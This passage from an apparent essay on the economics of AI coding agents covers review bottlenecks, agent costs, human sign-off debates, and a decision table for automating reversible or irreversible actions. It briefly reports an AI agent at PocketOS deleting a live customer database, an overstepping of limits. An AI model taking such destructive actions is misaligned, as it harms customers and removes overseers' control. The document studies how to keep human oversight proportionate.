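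*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that companies often budget for AI licences before budgeting for people to check the results, so the bottleneck moves from writing code to reviewing it. The best field evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) per engineer within a year.

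Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The researchers' preferred estimate is that using AI accounts for an increase of about 46%, though they are surer of the direction than the size. The company's total volume rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
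|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. People commented on about 1.7 times as many as before, and the number of reviewers grew by a similar factor, so careful review seems to have grown only as fast as the company added people to do it. The rest of the additional pull requests went to AI reviewers or were quickly approved without comment.

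The agents' running costs also rose. Spending on Claude Code went from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The cost per pull request rose more than tenfold, to about $19, so running an agent may not always be a minor expense for a deployer.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These measures miss outages and problems that take longer to appear. Source code is also easy to restore, so the result is reassuring about light review of code but is little evidence that light review is safe for payments or live databases.

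Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Teams and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't describe a method for separating the effect of auto mode from differences between users, which can be large. At the company above, developers who adopted AI early were far more productive than their colleagues even before they started using it. Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, somebody still has to review the extra pull requests.

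*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts how firms will respond to this pressure. Computing power makes automation cheaper, while verification becomes more expensive because experts are scarce and the results of longer tasks take longer to appear. Firms then deploy unverified work instead of slowing down, and hidden risks build up. The invoice company would face the same temptation if reviews cost $12, because checking everything would cost more than the employee, while the unchecked agent would still cost only $7. A deployer that rules out selective review may end up dropping review altogether.

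### What firms keep for people

Some companies let agents prepare a change and leave the last step to a person. According to Anthropic, an Adobe team uses auto mode to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished pull requests. Nuro's research agents work overnight and leave pull requests for the morning. In both cases, the agent's work is easy to discard until someone accepts it.

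A vendor chose these success stories, and they don't show how often firms decline to automate a task because its mistakes would be irreversible. The results from He and colleagues don't show this either. AI adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Developers may have been more cautious with older systems that many customers rely on, but the newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may suit AI tools better. Firms can also decide not to automate a task because of legal duties, poor results or the cost of setting up an agent, so a useful study would have to ask them which tasks they rejected and why.

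### Should irreversible work stay with people?

Li argues that people should lead some kinds of work even when all of it happens on a computer. The argument rests on five features that make a task hard to automate:

- Its consequences are irreversible.
- It depends on relationships between people, such as trust.
- Its rules are vague or contested.
- Opponents adapt to whatever the system does.
- A particular person has to answer for the outcome.

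Li recommends that a person lead any task that scores high on three or more of these factors, with AI providing analysis and drafts. End-of-life care, for example, scores high on four.

Irreversibility alone is not enough reason to keep a task with people. Li gives executed trades as an example of irreversible actions but still classes high-frequency market-making as suitable for AI. A database migration would probably be suitable too. It can be irreversible, and somebody may have to answer for it, but it seldom involves contested rules or delicate relationships. Li also distinguishes familiarity with a particular computer system, which AI can gradually acquire, from the understanding a doctor develops with a patient, which exists only because of their conversations.

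For tasks that do meet the test, Li thinks it is a mistake to let AI decide and have a person approve the result. Reviewers tend to accept what the system recommends. A doctor would also have to repeat most of the work of making a treatment plan to judge properly whether it suits a patient. Similarly, in the invoice example with $12 reviews, checking costs as much as doing the work. But having a person make the decision doesn't remove the problem, because a doctor who starts from an AI's draft may be swayed in the same way. Li's paper is conceptual, and nobody has tested whether the three-feature rule identifies the tasks that go wrong.

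Xu and colleagues are more worried about unnecessary approval. They say organisations keep human sign-off so that somebody is accountable when an agent makes a costly mistake. They accept sign-off for high-risk actions but object to making it the default, because that gives up much of the benefit of automation. It also leaves losses with users and the people who sign, who may be unable to pay for them. They would price the risk, arrange funds to cover it, and ask a person only when the review is likely to save more than it costs.

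Their approach covers only losses that someone can measure, verify and limit, and it excludes catastrophic risks. It would suit end-of-life care poorly, and Li would have little reason to reserve routine invoices for people. The practical disagreement is therefore about tasks that look measurable but where people dispute what counts as a loss.

Li gives the example of an algorithm that divides medical supplies among three refugee camps and sends only 10% to the third because infection rates are higher in the other two. The third camp houses a persecuted minority, so the division may save the most lives and still violate the humanitarian principle of impartiality. An insurer could price a late delivery, but it couldn't decide which of these aims matters more. Li's position is more convincing here, because pricing a loss requires people to agree on what the loss is. They do agree when an agent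 deletes a customer's database, so in that case it makes sense to ask whether a person's approval prevents enough deletions to be worth requiring.

Pricing also requires evidence about how often the agent fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that most deployers can't afford to test an agent's long sequences of actions thoroughly, so people have to supervise it while it works. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes automating a task when the available evaluations support it and otherwise sending it to human experts.

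That paper used 1,676 difficult questions about financial tables to test a system in which one AI component answers and another checks the answer. Extra rounds of revision did not reliably fix the answers, and errors could remain even after the checker became highly confident. These results suggest that a second model's approval does not prove a task is ready for automation, although a wrong answer to a test question is not an irreversible loss.

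Selective review can also erode reviewers' skills over time. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends showing people only changes that are contested, exceed the agent's authority or could have serious consequences, but warns that people who see only rare and difficult cases lose the routine practice they need to handle them. The invoice company could have employees process one invoice in 20 themselves, which would raise its average cost from $4.92 to $5.35. This would be worthwhile if it prevented a drop of about nine percentage points in the reviewers' catch rate.

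### A decision table

The table gives a starting point for each combination of reversibility, size of loss and who bears the loss. A loss is small if whoever bears it could absorb several in a year, and large if a single one could put them in serious financial trouble. An action counts as reversible only if the deployer has tested the process for undoing it and nobody is likely to rely on the mistake before it is undone.

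| Can someone restore the earlier state? | Size of one loss | Who bears it | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Small or large | Deployer | Automate without routine review |
| Yes | Small or large | Customers or outsiders | Automate, and pay for the disruption until the restoration is complete |
| No | Small | Deployer | Automate, review the riskiest actions and cap the total the agent can lose |
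| No | Small | Customers or outsiders | Do the same, but count their losses in the comparison and refund them |
| No | Large | Deployer | Let the agent prepare the action and a person carry it out, and insure what remains |
| No | Large | Customers or outsiders | Do the same, but only with enough money set aside to pay them |
| No, and money can't make up for the loss | Any | Anyone | Leave the decision to a person, unless good evidence shows that the agent causes less harm |

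The invoice agent belongs in the third row, or in the fifth if its worst mistake could cost $3 million. PocketOS's agent belonged in the sixth, because the company could not restore the live database itself and losing the data disrupted the rental firms' business. The agent could still have worked on the staging environment, leaving any deletion to Crane.

The exception in the last row matters because people make irreversible mistakes too. If hospital staff make a fatal error in 1 of every 10,000 medication orders and an agent would make one in 50,000, more patients will die if staff keep the work. But the hospital would need about 30,000 comparable orders without a fatal error before it could be reasonably confident that the agent was at least as safe as the staff. The hospital can gather that evidence without risking patients by having the agent draft orders that nobody carries out and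 asking doctors to judge the drafts against the staff's orders.
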